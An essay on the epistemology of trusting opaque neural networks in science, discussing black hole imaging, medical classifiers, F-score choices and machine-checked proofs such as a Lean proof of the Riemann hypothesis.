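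Scientists trust many instruments because a physical process connects them to the world. In a Geiger counter, a radioactive particle knocks an electron loose in a gas, that electron frees others, and the device detects the resulting charge. Users don't need to understand the process. Galileo kept improving his telescopes although the optics of his time could not explain how they worked. A network also runs on physical hardware, but someone with enough time could calculate the same outputs on paper, so its reliability must come from the function it computes. The same is true of a simulation, but scientists know which principles a simulation applies and under what conditions they hold, while for a network they know only the arithmetic.

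Trust in experts has a different basis. A physicist may accept a theorem from a mathematician without following the proof, but somebody must have examined the proof, because a good reputation cannot make a theorem true. Duede argues that even if a network had reasons for its outputs, nobody could examine them. Feature attribution only estimates how the output would change with other inputs, and scientists do not normally have to infer a colleague's reasons that way.

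Duede concludes that trust in networks needs its own account, and expects that account to draw on experiments with the networks themselves. The contrast with instruments is only partial, since scientists long used mercury thermometers because of observed correlations. But a thermometer that is right at 20 and 40 degrees will very probably be right at 30, because mercury expands smoothly. A network can classify a picture correctly and then fail when a few pixels change, so a successful test of a network supports conclusions about a much smaller range of cases.

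### Conditions for imaging black holes

Doboszewski and Elder try to specify what evidence would be enough to rely on an opaque network in black hole imaging. The Event Horizon Telescope collaboration collects data faster than it can analyse them. Its 2024 image of the black hole in M87 used observations from 2018, and a planned extension would increase observing time from about a week a year to about three months. Machine learning could speed up the analysis, but the telescopes record only part of the information an image requires, so any program has to fill in the rest with assumptions.

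A search for asteroids in the Hubble Space Telescope archive shows how an opaque method can work well. 11,482 volunteers identified 1,488 asteroid trails in the images. Researchers trained a network on these and ran it on the whole archive, where it found 2,487 more candidates. Experts confirmed 1,701 of them, or 68 percent. Nobody needed to know how the network worked, but the results were trustworthy largely because experts checked them.

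Doboszewski and Elder derive four conditions from cases like this:

- the training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities;
- researchers keep track of biases that their own choices may introduce;
- researchers test the method where other methods have already given them access to the phenomenon;
- the results agree with those of independent methods.

The first three are enough for a network that monitors known black holes at a resolution the telescope has already achieved. For uses beyond that, Doboszewski and Elder also require agreement with independent methods.

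A model can fail on data that differ from its training data. In 2022 Francisco Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues trained a model to use the properties of a single simulated galaxy to estimate how much matter its universe contained. It was accurate to about 10 percent. But a model trained on one set of simulations, IllustrisTNG, failed on another, SIMBA, and a model trained on SIMBA failed on IllustrisTNG. Because nobody knew what the models had learned, it was hard to tell which difference between the simulations caused the failures.

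The imaging program PRIMO raises a related problem, although it does not use a deep network. It analyzed 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes to learn which fine structures usually accompany which broad ones, then used these correlations to produce an image of M87 about twice as sharp as the original. Simulations of this kind cannot reproduce all the observations of Sagittarius A*, and scientists have been unable to find out why.

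Suppose that in every simulation a wide ring has a thin, bright inner edge. A program trained on these simulations will add such an edge to any wide ring, whether or not the real one has it. Tests on further simulations would not expose the mistake, because those rings would have the same edge. Scientists cannot correct for the mistake if they do not know which assumption in the simulations is wrong. Replacing PRIMO with a perfectly transparent program would not help, because the fault is in the simulations it learned from.

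This is less worrying for M87, where some simulations do reproduce the observations. Researchers also found that PRIMO could reconstruct images after training on random blobs instead of simulated black holes, though less efficiently. But the black hole's mass in the training simulations came partly from the earlier image, which used the same data, so agreement between the two images is weaker evidence than it seems. Two methods that are each wrong 10 percent of the time will both be wrong only 1 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but up to 10 percent of the time if they share a source of error. Doboszewski and Elder advise against relying on details finer than the telescopes can resolve, because no independent method can confirm them.

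Under these conditions, scientists can trust an opaque method most easily when another method could do the same job, at least on a sample. They have much less reason to trust it when it is the only method available, which is also when its results would be most valuable.

### Right answers and control

A network can also pass its tests for the wrong reasons. Ratti describes one that classifies medical images as cancerous using non-medical information that ended up in the images. If the test images contain the same information, the test will not reveal the problem. An independent method can reveal it, but only if it does not rely on that information too.

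Ratti describes such cases as a loss of epistemic control. Epistemic control has two parts. Tracking means that a method responds to the standards of the field, and tracing means that at least one scientist can explain in the field's terms how the method reached its result. Biologists have both for the standard technique for copying DNA, because they can compare each step with accepted benchmarks and explain how the steps led to the outcome. Control comes in degrees and does not guarantee success, since a method can be easy to follow and still be wrong.

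As Ratti points out, scientists keep part of this control because they decide how to measure success, and that decision can change which network comes out ahead. Precision, P, is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall, R, is the share of real cases that the network flags. A common measure combines them:

F = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R).

Suppose one network for detecting tumours has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, and another has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9. Both have an F-score of 0.72 when β = 1. When β = 2, which gives more weight to recall, the first scores 0.64 and the second 0.82. When β = 0.5, the first scores 0.82 and the second 0.64. The data don't determine β, so doctors have to choose it.

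This lets doctors choose which errors to accept, but not which features the network uses. A network that recognised the hospital instead of the tumour could score well for every value of β. Reliability tests can therefore show that a network's answers meet a field's standards, which is a form of tracking, but they contribute little to tracing.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can sometimes avoid having to trust the network. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to 1,834 cases, which took a computer more than a month to check. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that mathematics had become partly experimental, because the proof depended on the reliability of a machine. Tyler Burge disagreed. He argued that a mathematician who uses a result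 proved that morning relies on memory without first testing it, and that Appel and Haken could rely in the same way on a program that did what they would have done by hand.

In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Kevin Davey accept Burge's argument only for programs whose methods their users understand. They imagine a network that has learned to recognise which graphs can be coloured with four colours and has never made a mistake. If it classified all 1,834 cases as colourable, mathematicians would have strong evidence but not a proof.

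Scientists would be better off if the network produced something they could check. In 2023 researchers used a language model to write programs that search for cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of the digits 0, 1 and 2 in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The largest known cap set for lists of eight digits had 496 members until one of the programs found one with 512. Although this set was hard to find, it is easy to check, because any two lists determine the only third list that could break the rule. Checking the set only requires going through the 130,816 pairs and confirming that the third list is never in the set.

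Duede and Davey argue that the same approach works for proofs too long for anyone to read. An opaque system writes the proof in a formal language, and a simple program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by an accepted rule. People understand the checker, so they can know the theorem is true even if they don't understand the proof or how the system found it.

The Riemann hypothesis is now the most striking example. Proposed in 1859, it concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected with the prime numbers. It states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function is zero only at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof in the formal language Lean, found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's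 most famous problem*. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) describes computer checks that also confirmed a 76,000-line version posted on November 25.

At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, a person would need about 16 years to read the long version and less than four weeks to read the short one. Nobody has to read either to know that the hypothesis is true, but people do have to check that the statement proved in Lean really is the Riemann hypothesis. That statement is only a few lines long.

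A mathematician who relies on the check alone knows that the hypothesis is true but not why. Even reading every line might not explain why, because a reader can follow each step without seeing which ideas make the proof work. Mathematicians want those ideas partly because they may help with other problems, and are more likely to find them in 76,000 lines than in 17 million.

Duede and Davey leave open whether other sciences could use similar checkers. A checker could confirm that a theory proposed by an AI system implies a particle of a certain mass, but physicists would still have to look for the particle in real collisions to find out whether it exists.
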